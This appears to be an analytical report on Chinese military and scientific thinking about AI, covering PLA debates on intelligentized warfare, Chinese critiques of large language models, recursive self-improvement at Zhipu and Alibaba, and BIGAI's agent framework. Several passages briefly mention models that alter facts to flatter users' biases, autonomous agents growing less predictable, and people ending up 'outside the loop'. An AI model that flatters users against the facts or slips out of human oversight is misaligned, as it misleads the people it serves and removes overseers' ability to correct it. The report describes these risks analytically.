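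*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola 2025) explains that the PLA and the Party leadership define the current form of war and design military strategy around it. That form is still informatized warfare, and official sources place intelligentized warfare in its earliest phase. Anyone who denies that AI will bring a new form of war contradicts an official forecast, which may help explain why the plainest denial comes from two civilians.

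### Better units, looser networks, faster decisions

In 2020, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University examined how AI affects an informatized force at three levels.

The lowest level is the single unit, such as an aircraft or a drone. AI helps it interpret radar and radio signals, and reduces the money and, above all, the time that unmanned units require. Jia and Wang estimate that training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs 3 to 11 million dollars, whereas an air force can copy a trained program as often as it likes. One such program, which beat an experienced American pilot in simulated air combat, ran on a 35-dollar computer.

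The next level is the structure that connects the units. An informatized force is a network, but it depends on a few key nodes, such as command centres and early-warning aircraft, and fails if it loses them. A drone swarm has no such centre, so the survivors of an attack can regroup and carry on. Jia and Wang also invoke Lanchester's square law, by which fighting strength grows with the square of a force's numbers. Twice as many drones, each as good as before, would have four times the strength. (Jia and Wang call this exponential growth, but it is only quadratic.)

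The last level is the tempo of fighting. American theorists describe combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a modern fighter jet, the sensors are faster than the pilot, so the pilot's decisions slow the loop. AI can speed up those decisions, and a side that completes its loops much faster can leave its enemy unable to keep up.

Jia and Wang nevertheless call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) and describe the result as "informatization plus specialized intelligence". One reason they give is that AI is a branch of information technology, not a whole class of revolutionary technology like gunpowder, machines or computers. The other is that it applies to battles and campaigns but not to strategy, because a dispute between great powers lacks the clear rules of a game and much of what decides it can't be turned into data.

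The classification proves little, since nuclear weapons were a kind of bomb and still changed strategy. Jia and Wang also accept that a faster loop can make an opponent's whole system collapse, which is roughly what other authors mean when they predict a revolution. Their argument about strategy is stronger, and it depends on what AI can and can't do.

### The premise about narrow AI

Jia and Wang assumed that current AI sorts data by finding correlations, and therefore suits tasks with clear boundaries, clear rules and results that are easy to score, such as board games, image recognition and translation. They held that better algorithms, more data and faster hardware would not change this, and that such systems could not evolve directly into general AI. They criticised a 2016 newspaper article whose author had concluded from AlphaGo that computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration.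 They objected that one sensational case cannot support a forecast about war.

Their caution about AlphaGo was sound, but the wider premise has held up poorly. Even in 2020, it was imprecise to say that neural networks process data by explicit rules. Programmers write the training procedure, but the network learns through training how to tell a tank from a truck. The larger problem is that by 2026 a single language model can translate, write software, summarise intelligence and draft a plan, and developers turn such models into agents that carry out long tasks. This breadth came largely from more data, more computing power and better algorithms. The Transformer began in 2017 as a system for translation, one of Jia and Wang's examples of a bounded task.

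The premise is still partly right. Strategic decisions remain much harder to score than games or software, so there is reason to doubt that AI will be a good strategist, but much less reason to call it narrow.

### Why nuclear deterrence might stand

The claim that AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact hardly depends on the premise about narrow AI, because Jia and Wang mostly argue from physics and geography. Drones with conventional warheads can't break open a hardened missile silo. They lack the range to search every valley and tunnel in a large country for mobile launchers, and no navy has enough unmanned submersibles to find every missile submarine in an ocean. Missiles in mid-flight move too fast for drones to intercept. More intelligence doesn't help if sensors receive nothing, because software can work only with the signals they pick up.

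That last point holds only when there is no signal at all. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, and no submarine is perfectly silent. AI could therefore make hiding harder by degrees, although an attacker would still need to find nearly every weapon. A more serious objection is that AI might speed up science, as Rong and Hu expect, and help design sensors without the limits of 2020 hardware. Jia and Wang allow for this in their closing footnote, where they write that technology does not develop in a straight line and may leap suddenly.

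Jia and Wang's view of conventional war is more doubtful. They think AI makes peace between China and the United States more stable, because each can already wreck the other's airfields, carriers and radar stations, and AI increases that threat while both sides still depend on these targets. But the threat deters reliably only if the side that is hit first can still retaliate. By their own account, a force that loses its key nodes stops working, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. They suggest that swarms might survive such an attack and retaliate, but only in the long term. Until then, better AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't change the form of war.

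### A new form with the same essence

In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang Long accepts the new form of war that Jia and Wang deny. The article appeared in the navy's official newspaper, *People's Navy*, in a series meant to teach naval personnel about intelligentized warfare. Zhang expects flatter command networks, mixed formations of people and machines, a growing share of unmanned forces, and the end of human-centred control. Zhang adds that AI may lower the threshold for war and widen the range of groups that wage it, and rejects both "contemptuous" and "omnipotent" theories of AI.

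According to Zhang, AI cannot change the essence of war, which remains "the politics of bloodshed". War still serves politics, some wars are still just and others unjust, and soldiers and ordinary people still decide who wins. Zhang's examples of what people contribute are the courage to attempt what looks impossible and the determination to win in close combat.

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that AI has no political purposes of its own. This is still true of military AI in 2026, which governments and commanders use for their own ends, but it would stop being true if people lost control of a very capable system. The second is that machines can't replace human courage in deciding a war. Zhang's own forecast undermines this premise, because as unmanned forces do more of the fighting, the bravery of front-line troops matters less and factories, software and supplies matter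 more.

The claim about people is also old Party teaching. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons are important in war but people are decisive, and someone writing in a navy newspaper would have little freedom to disagree. So the passage is poor evidence of how capable Zhang thinks AI will become.

A *PLA Daily* article of October 2026, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), gives a better reason for caution. It points out that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command as well as technology. In 1940, for example, France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them to support infantry, while Germany built armoured divisions around them and won quickly. This suggests that AI may change war slowly, but not that the change will be small, since tanks did transform war once an army had reorganised to use them.

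### Revolutionary if AI goes far enough

In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reviewed articles mostly from 2017 to 2020. Some predicted a break in how war is fought and some saw continuity, and Iida also found a conditional position between the two. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University, who predicted a break, compared AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Wang Li, of a research academy belonging to a state electronics company, saw AI as a continuation of informatization that would change war gradually.

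Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering combined the two views in 2019. Li reasoned that because AI is a kind of information technology, intelligentized warfare must be a higher level of informatized warfare. But Li also held that AI might bring changes as great as those of mechanization or nuclear weapons, depending on how far it develops. Iida considers this position the broadest common ground in the PLA debate, though this is an informed judgement rather than a count. The position is easy to share because it doesn't commit anyone to a forecast.

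Li's premise is that the limits of AI in 2019 might be temporary. The progress since then supports it, but Li named no level of ability at which the revolution would begin, so nobody can tell whether AI has reached it. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng were more specific in a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola summarise. They divided the change into three phases:

- **Germination**, which peaks by 2030, with AI handling routine work such as intelligence analysis.
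- **Development**, around the 2050s, with drones and small swarms that fight increasingly without human direction.
- **Maturity**, at no stated date, with AGI in charge of whole formations and deciding for itself how to plan and conduct operations.

Hu and Sun accept that general AI would transform command, but they put it several decades away, far enough that a planner in 2021 could ignore it. Language models have improved so quickly that this estimate now looks much less reliable.

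In a *PLA Daily* article of 12 November 2026, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng place the threshold elsewhere, at a critical scale of AI use. Before that point, in an "enabling" stage, AI improves parts of a force but leaves its overall structure unchanged. After it, AI turns from an optional extra into a necessity, and the force enters a period of "qualitative change" in command, decision-making and organisation. In a final stage, the force learns, adapts and evolves by itself.

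Sheng and colleagues think the qualitative change comes from how widely an army uses AI, not from how intelligent the AI is. Installing target-recognition software in every tank doesn't change how an army is organized. But if software also assigns targets across all its units, the army may need fewer headquarters and a different chain of command, even though none of the software comes close to human ability. This is a serious objection to Jia and Wang, who thought specialized AI could only improve the old form of war, not create a new one. But Sheng and colleagues don't say where the critical point lies, so their forecast is as hard to test as Li's.

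### What PLA authors write about most

Three surveys give a broader picture than any single article. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed a full year of military theory in *PLA Daily* for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, read journals, newspapers and statements by senior officers for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Puranen and Kukkola compared Chinese with Russian writing.

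| Survey | Chinese material | Period | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takagi | All *PLA Daily* articles on military theory, about 370 | 2023 | 132 articles refer to intelligentization or military AI |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers | January 2024 to July 2025 | The main aim is to connect and speed up existing military functions |
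| Puranen and Kukkola | Books, journal articles and newspaper commentary | January 2014 to October 2024 | Six shared assumptions, including that AI transforms military power |

Takagi counted 40 articles on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and feel, and 10 on situational awareness (knowing what is happening on the battlefield). These are mostly existing tasks that AI might do better. The counts don't measure how large a change the writers expected, and they cover only one newspaper in 2023. Takagi chose that year because Xi had stressed intelligentization at the Party congress in October 2022, and wrongly adds that the 2017 congress had not mentioned the concept.

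The articles disagreed about how far AI would go. Some authors pointed out that reconnaissance data comes without labels, that enemies plant false information, and that a model like ChatGPT can't be trusted on military subjects missing from its training data. One wrote that until the "technological singularity" arrives, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it. If the singularity is the moment when machines surpass people, this is nearly true by definition and doesn't help predict when that will happen. Others cited AI's high scores in law and biology examinations and thought it might well outperform most commanders. They expected AI to help with decisions at first, then write whole plans, and finally dominate decision-making on the battlefield.

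One author answered the sceptics by arguing that the problems of present-day war might disappear as London's horse manure did. In the early twentieth century the city had 300,000 horses, and their manure seemed an insoluble problem until cars made it irrelevant. The comparison usefully shows that new technology can remove a problem without solving it, but data that an enemy has falsified would remain a problem in any form of war that relies on data.

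Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors were more interested in engineering than in a revolution in warfare. They wanted AI to strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They proposed building AI into each step, combining information from land, sea, air and other domains, getting several AI agents to work together, and improving data transmission. They also wrote often about logistics. Many PLA decision-makers were beginning to see that closer integration would create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The study (RAND, 2026) came from a centre devoted to the geopolitics of AGI, and its sample period includes the month in which Rong and Hu published, but AGI is not among the main themes it lists.

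Puranen and Kukkola reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that Chinese writing is more futuristic than Russian. Russian authors tend to treat AI as a powerful new tool for familiar purposes, and some predict it will make weapons five to 15 times as effective. Chinese authors expect it to reshape military organisation and merge human with machine thinking, and many hope that an early lead would let China leap ahead of the United States.

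The two findings are compatible, since an officer can believe that AI will transform war and still work mostly on data links. Puranen and Kukkola also grouped passages into themes and then distilled shared assumptions, which can hide dissent. For instance, they cite Jia and Wang on the low cost of unmanned weapons, which hardly anyone disputes, but Jia and Wang reject the idea of a new form of war. Puranen and Kukkola don't report how many texts support each assumption, so a reader can't tell whether the writers who expect AI to transform war are a majority or only the most quotable.

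### After the AGI article

Neither Takagi's categories nor RAND's main themes include general AI, so they can't show how often PLA authors discuss it. Writing from before 2025 does mention general AI, as in Hu and Sun's third phase, but as a distant prospect. Researchers can check publications from 2026 to see whether Rong and Hu's January 2025 article started a wider discussion.

Sizov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site Internetua, described two articles on AI by senior authors that *China Military Science* carried in August 2026. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, have algorithms produce the best plans, and automate decisions in real time. Zhu expects fairly small investments to yield large strategic advantages. The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University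 of Defense Technology, recommends that people and machines work together more closely in command. Sizov does not mention AGI in describing either article, though a short news report could leave out a passing reference.

*PLA Daily* wrote often about AI that year, mostly about systems the PLA has or could soon have. It warned about models that alter facts to suit a user's biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. In November an article on command, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it. The newspaper also repeatedly said that AI can't replace commanders, a claim that Lim (2026) examines in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

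The language of "enabling", which Rong and Hu had rejected, is common in these articles, but it doesn't always signal modest expectations. One sentence in the opening of PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) says both that AI is "enabling" every stage of an operation and that it is profoundly changing the form of war. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, October 2026) reports on a Rocket Force brigade that uses AI to make simulated combat more realistic. An accompanying comment calls AI a "new tool", then compares it to the firearms that replaced swords and spears.

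Civilian strategists also treat AGI and military AI separately. A June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has one chapter on American and Chinese paths to AGI and another, by a different author, on military AI.

Rong and Hu's article has no obvious sequel that uses the term AGI. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because *PLA Daily* publishes so much. If one of 370 theory articles published in a year dealt with AGI, a reader who picked ten at random would have about a 97 percent chance of missing it. Classified studies would not appear in the newspaper at all.

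Some of Rong and Hu's worries returned in two later articles that don't use the words AGI or superintelligence, so a search for those terms would miss both. In *把握军事智能体建设规律*, published in *PLA Daily* in August 2026, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao discuss military agents, which are AI systems that can identify targets, assess a situation and plan their own actions. They expect these agents to keep improving themselves, and warn that agents become less predictable as they become more autonomous. Sheng and colleagues went further in November, writing that people may eventually end up "outside the loop".

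## Chinese scientists on whether large language models lead to general AI

Rong and Hu called large language models "a representative form of AGI". Many of China's best-known AI scientists would disagree. They find the models useful but doubt that a system trained mostly to predict text can match a human mind, however large it becomes. The companies that build China's models are more hopeful. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have described a route from today's models to AGI.

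*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, by Hannas and colleagues, documents the views of ten scientists using Chinese articles, interviews and speeches, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The scientists differ on how serious the models' limitations are. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and is the most critical, holds that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. Zhu compares China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the Moon. Huang Tiejun expects larger models to keep improving, but thinks general AI will also need brain-inspired methods and embodiment, meaning a body or some other way to act on its surroundings. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, took a similar position in 2024.

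Hannas and colleagues also searched for papers since 2021, mainly Chinese, that mention both language models and general AI. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that address problems in getting from language models to general AI. Because the 24 were selected this way, they can't show how common the doubts are. Zhu is an author of six. Several others try to improve language models, for instance by adapting them to specialised fields or making fine-tuning more efficient, and researchers can do such work while still expecting the models to lead to general AI.

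### Words without a world

The objection that language models have no contact with the physical world is clearest in a paper from Zhu's institute. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a supercomputer feeds experiences to a brain that lives in a tank. The brain can use the word "vat", but its word has no connection to any real vat. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

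1. Words get their meaning from a connection to the things they describe.
2. A language model learns only how words relate to other words.
3. So it doesn't understand what it writes, and people who see intelligence in its output are supplying the meaning themselves.

Others on the CSET list make the point less strongly. Tang said in 2024 that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, thinks large language models can't truly understand physical reality.

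The linguist Yuan Yulin of the University of Macau thinks that language models can gain knowledge of the world by learning from text. In *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, Yuan (2025) analyses sentences containing "table" and "hungry", and argues that ordinary text records how people deal with objects and sensations, so a language model trained on enough of it can build an approximate model of the world. Yuan compares this to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows but can still work out something about the objects that cast them. Yuan concludes that language models can lead to AGI even if language is a tool for communicating and not for thinking.

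Yuan's reply is a good answer to the claim that the models know nothing about the world. The second premise, that they learn only from text, is also less true than it was. Many models now train on images and sound, and an agent that runs a program and reads the error message is learning from something other than text. The objection still has force for physical skills. Text rarely records how hard to grip a wet glass, and a robot that has to clear rubble needs a lot of this kind of knowledge.

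Giving AI a body may not make it general either. In *The Grail Quest*, Xue and Liu see a paradox in the idea of AI that is both embodied and general. They recommend the more modest goal of a system that has a local model of the world, acts for itself, and is general only within its own environment.

### Cause and effect

Zhu also holds that language models can't reason about causes or mathematics, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, lists weak logical reasoning among their main flaws. The causal criticism draws heavily on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who described a ladder with three rungs. A system on the lowest rung detects that two things occur together, such as a falling barometer and a storm. A system on the second can predict what an action would do, for example that pushing the barometer's needle down won't bring rain. A system on the third can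 work out what would have happened if things had been different. Pearl's followers argued that a program that learns from correlations stays on the lowest rung, because the same correlations can have different causes.

Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, think GPT-4 and similar models refuted this criticism by displaying causal abilities that it had ruled out. A likely reason is that text contains not only correlations but also explanations and reports of what happened when people tried something. Wu and Yu still see value in giving AI agents a separate engine for causal inference. Xu, a philosopher at Fudan University, is less impressed, and argues in *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* that the models' way of breaking language into tokens and linking them statistically continues David Hume's theory of knowledge, which leaves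 too little room for imagination. On this view, the same flaw causes both hallucinations (confident false statements) and weak reasoning about what might have been.

The criticism about mathematics has failed. By the end of 2026, AI models had proved several famous open conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. This also counts against the January 2025 claim by Hannas and colleagues that the models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge.

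A proof requires no knowledge of cause and effect, so mathematics can't settle the causal question. Finding faults in software is a better test. In September 2026 Tang described an agent at Zhipu that investigated why a data transfer was slow. The news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), reported that the agent followed a chain of calls between two programming languages and found a lock that one part of the program never released. After the repair, the transfer's share of overhead fell from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent, which confirmed the agent's causal diagnosis. But software is unusually easy to experiment on. The critics' doubts are harder to dismiss for a model that advises on a war or an economy, where events can't be repeated to test a diagnosis.

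### Goals of their own

Zhu's requirement that a general AI set its own tasks and act from its own values also counts against language models. A language model responds to requests, so it has no reason to explore, and Zhu thinks a mind that doesn't explore can't become general.

This is still mostly right as a description of current models. In 2026 agents break a large job into smaller goals and design their own experiments, but Tang says that at Zhipu people still define the objectives and review every high-risk change. It is weaker as an argument against general AI, because it depends on how general AI is defined. If the term means matching people across most cognitive tasks, a system that does any task on request would qualify without having goals of its own. A military would probably prefer that kind of system, since an AI staff officer with its own goals would be a liability.

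Zhu's point is more persuasive for research, where choosing a good question is part of the work. Wang Lingyi's survey *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), which the Chinese business site Huxiu republished from a WeChat account, lists the ability to pose questions independently among the signs that self-improving AI has reached a new stage.

### Learning something new

Li Wu, who directs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, called current neural networks "relatively specialized". Zheng points to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Hannas and colleagues support the criticism that these networks transfer poorly to new tasks by citing a set of visual puzzles that, by their figures, people solve about 80 percent of the time and the best AI systems about 30 percent. The AI figure was already out of date when they published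 it, because OpenAI's o3 model had passed 75 percent on a version of the test in December 2024. Li Wu's description is also hard to reconcile with the variety of work that a single model can do in 2026.

A narrower criticism still holds, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, shares it. In a transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang says that agents are limited because they can't learn continually, and that only a model with this ability would deserve to be called the next generation. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so a model that works out how a company's accounts are organised on Monday may have to start again on Tuesday unless somebody saves its notes.

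Saved notes and better tools help language models a lot. Wang Lingyi describes a system called ELITE that raised a model's score on a hard software benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 percent by revising only the software around the model. Changing a model's parameters is more difficult. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen, improving for eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. This is some evidence that language models can learn continually, but the result falls far short of how an employee gets better at every part of a job.

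### The cost of scale

Zheng objects that the models use too much data and computing power, and Zhang Yaqin objects that they compute inefficiently. Xu Bo, director of the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, with learning rules closer to the brain's.

They are right about the expense, which is a good reason to look for a cheaper method, but it doesn't show that the expensive one will fail. The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling. According to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), Alibaba reduced training costs by nearly 90 percent with the new design of its Qwen3.8-Flash model. Companies tend to spend such savings on larger models. Alibaba expects its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max.

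### Li Deyi on machine cognition

Li Deyi, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who works at the Academy of Military Sciences' institute of systems engineering, belongs to neither camp. Li's essay *智创未来，未来已来* (*Science & Technology Review*, 2026) describes three cognitive revolutions: the first brought by writing and education, the second by modern science, and the third, now under way, by the partnership of human and machine intelligence.

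Li argues that all cognition rests on matter, energy, structure and time. Brains and computers both have these, and both use energy to maintain order, so Li thinks their intelligence does not differ in kind. Li expects it to become normal for machines to surpass people in intelligence, as they already do in strength.

The four elements (matter, energy, structure and timing) are too general to support this. Machines that don't think, such as washing machines, have them too, so something else must explain why brains think.

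Li also argues that a machine could do a lifetime's thinking in three seconds. A human life lasts about 3 billion seconds, which at a thousand mental steps a second makes 3 trillion steps, and a machine could take a trillion steps a second. Li calls this "brute-force thinking" (暴力思维) and illustrates it with pi, which took mathematicians thousands of years to work out to a few decimal places and computers about 70 years to extend to a trillion. But a processor does far less in one clock cycle than a brain does in one thought, and the brain's billions of neurons work at the same time. Pi is also an ideal problem for brute force, because the method for calculating it is already known.

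Li is closer to the critics on method. Li credits deep learning and language models with the current breakthrough, but wants machines to go beyond the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by developing memory and learning through a body. These machines would also combine logical rules, neural networks and learning from action. More memory and a robot body might well help, but they wouldn't take a machine beyond Turing's model in the mathematical sense, since ordinary computers can manage memory and control a robot.

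The essay is about civilisation and doesn't discuss war. It shows that a senior scientist at the PLA's main research institution expects machines to surpass human intelligence, but it doesn't show how or when the PLA might use them.

### The companies that aim for AGI

Liang has given the most detailed Chinese case for reaching AGI through language models. National Business Daily reporters Li Lei and Wen Menghua obtained the transcript of the investor meeting, and an institution involved in the investment told the newspaper it was genuine (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (EconoTimes, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, 2026). Huxiu published a fuller version, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning that software had transcribed the recording and that names and numbers might be wrong.

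Liang describes progress toward AGI as a staircase:

1. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers (2025).
2. Agents, which act as well as answer (2026).
3. Continual learning.
4. A "singularity", when a model can do everything people can and develops its own successor.
5. Embodied intelligence, such as robots that do housework or care for the elderly.

Liang expects general AI to come first and thinks it will make robots easier to build, whereas the critics Tang (in 2024) and Zhu thought general AI needs a body to develop. DeepSeek therefore leaves 3D and video generation aside. Liang also believes that larger models will keep getting better. He says that talk of a limit to scaling may suit Silicon Valley, but that China has never had enough chips to find out whether there is one.

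Liang's staircase is a forecast, and its third step is an unsolved research problem. He told the investors that many methods exist but gave no date.

Tang has moved closer to Liang's position. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November 2026 Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight. Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and has assigned 60 percent of it to that goal. Alibaba's Qwen team also says its most important aim is higher intelligence and faster self-evolution.

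### Models that improve themselves

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and the improved version carries out the next round of improvement. Using AI to speed up another program doesn't count. Letting a model think longer about one question doesn't count either, because nothing carries over to the next question.

In Zhipu's example, its GLM-5.3-Flash model spent two weeks optimising the software that runs it, and tripled the amount of work the system could handle. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which were poorly documented and lacked some basic software. Tang found that the agents rarely got stuck on writing code. More often they didn't know why a change had made things worse, so engineers built quick tests to locate the fault. Tang wrote that full self-improvement was still far away but that "the smallest loop already exists".

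Alibaba announced at its September 2026 conference that Qwen3.8-Max had run for a month without human involvement, designing experiments, preparing data and diagnosing errors over 33 rounds. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which carries the company's press release, reports that the updated model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba attributes part of the gain to other training improvements, so it is unclear how many of the five points came from the autonomous run.

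The two scores also can't show whether the process was speeding up. Suppose the first round adds 1 point and each later round adds 80 percent as much as the one before. The total gain then approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. If each round added more than the last, the total would have no such limit. The result of every round would have to be published to tell these cases apart.

Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the field and found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Wen found no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Wang Lingyi adds that checking whether a change really helped is a practical obstacle, accounting for 75 to 94 percent of the cost in one analysis. Human review is also still common. AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent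 of proposed changes go through with little human interaction.

None of this proves right the critics who called language models a dead end. A model that runs a month of experiments on its own successor is doing work that few of them expected from a text predictor, even if it still needs a clear score to improve.

### How scarce chips affect the choice

Liang attributes nearly every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power. According to the transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. The largest foreign models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese ones use tens of billions. Matching them would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for training alone. In the summary by Phoenix (凤凰网), *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang estimates that China is 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the computing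 power. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports an estimate from a January 2026 panel with speakers from Alibaba, Tencent, Kimi and Zhipu that China's chance of taking the lead was no higher than 20 percent.

Such a shortage of chips can lead a laboratory to choose a route it considers scientifically inferior. Suppose that language models have a 60 percent chance of reaching general AI with plenty of chips but only a 10 percent chance with a twentieth as many, while a brain-inspired design that needs few chips has a 15 percent chance either way. A laboratory with plenty of chips should choose language models, and one with a twentieth as many should choose the brain-inspired design, even though both agree about the science. A Chinese laboratory's choice of route is therefore weak evidence of what its scientists believe about language models.

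The shortage also gives scientists outside the language-model mainstream a better case for funding. In the interview that Yuan reported, Zhu urged China to explore "small data" and models of human cognition instead of copying the American reliance on computing power. *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, also presents redesigning machine cognition as a response to American chip restrictions. It draws on the manager of a start-up incubator that Zhu's institute helped to found. The manager, who has an obvious interest in the alternative, contrasts AI's energy use with the brain's.

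Chip scarcity can't be the original reason for the interest in other routes. The government approved the China Brain Project in 2016, more than six years before Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Scarcity also hasn't driven the main companies away from language models. DeepSeek responded by making its models cheaper to run, and Zhipu by learning to use Chinese chips. Liang thinks the software for those chips will soon be good enough and that the remaining bottleneck is how many chips the factories can make. If production grows, the practical case for other routes will weaken, and their supporters will have to rely on the scientific case.

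Some of the alternatives also need a lot of computing power. Even SpikingBrain took hundreds of processors to train, and Xue and Liu argue that the pursuit of general AI with a body has helped push up demand for computing power and energy.

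## The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is running the best-known Chinese attempt to reach general AI without scaling up a language model. Its director, Zhu Songchun, wants to build an agent that learns from little data and uses its own values to work out what needs doing. The institute has a mathematical theory of such an agent, a test for it, and a prototype, a virtual little girl named Tong Tong. Journal papers describe the theory and the test in detail, but nearly everything known about how well the prototype works comes from its developers.

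### Zhu Songchun and the institute's backers

*'I have to do it'* (Thao and Ngo, 2025) recounts that Zhu was born in 1968 and grew up in a small grocery store in Hubei province. He earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under the mathematician David Mumford, became known for his work in computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and returned to China in 2020 to found the institute. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the institute as a non-profit that has support from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology and works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

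CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute as the only Chinese laboratory whose sole mission is AGI. It has room for 1,000 staff, though that figure reflects its ambition more than its size. It has recruited about 30 leading scientists with degrees from American and British universities, several of whom trained under US government programmes.

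The institute describes itself on its English *About Us* page as a team pursuing "artificial general intelligence", so it uses 通用人工智能 in the stronger sense.

### Small data, big tasks

Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". In the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he writes that he helped pioneer the opposite approach, large data for small tasks, from the early 1990s, and has argued for his current one since 2010.

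Under the old approach, engineers train a program to recognise cups by showing it a million labelled photographs. With the new approach, an agent that has seen a few cups should be able to fill one, wash one, and guess that a person reaching for one is thirsty. Zhu thinks it can do this because it already understands something about gravity, liquids and what people want. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces a March 2025 feature in which Zhu compares language models to parrots, which can imitate many words, and AGI to crows, which pursue their own goals in the real world.

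The slogan is more plausible for tasks than for perception. A crow has watched the world for months before it solves a puzzle, and Zhu's colleagues suggest using large labelled datasets to train the parts of their agent that recognise objects. So the agent may need little data only if the data used to train its perception is not counted.

### How a task arises from values

The fullest statement of the theory is by He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, with Zhu as last author. They describe an agent by three things:

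- **U** is the set of its skills, {u1, u2, ..., uN}. Each skill takes in a scene and produces an output, such as the names of the objects in it. A skill counts as active once its accuracy passes a threshold.
- **V** is the set of its value functions, such as health, comfort or responsibility. Each one measures how good a situation is in that respect.
- **C** is the cognitive architecture, which chooses among the values and skills and turns them into tasks.

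The agent represents a scene as a "parse graph", a diagram whose nodes are objects and people and whose links are relations such as "on" or "heats". In slightly simplified notation, C takes a scene x and does four things:

1. V* = SelectV(V; θ), where θ is the agent's profile, meaning its personality and upbringing. This picks the values that matter now.
2. U* = SelectU(U, V*, x). This picks the skills that could serve those values.
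3. G = Parse(x, U*). This builds a graph of the scene as it is.
4. G′ = Plan(x, U*, V*). This builds a graph of a future scene that would score higher on the chosen values.

The task is the path from G to G′. Once the agent has that path, ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can find the actions.

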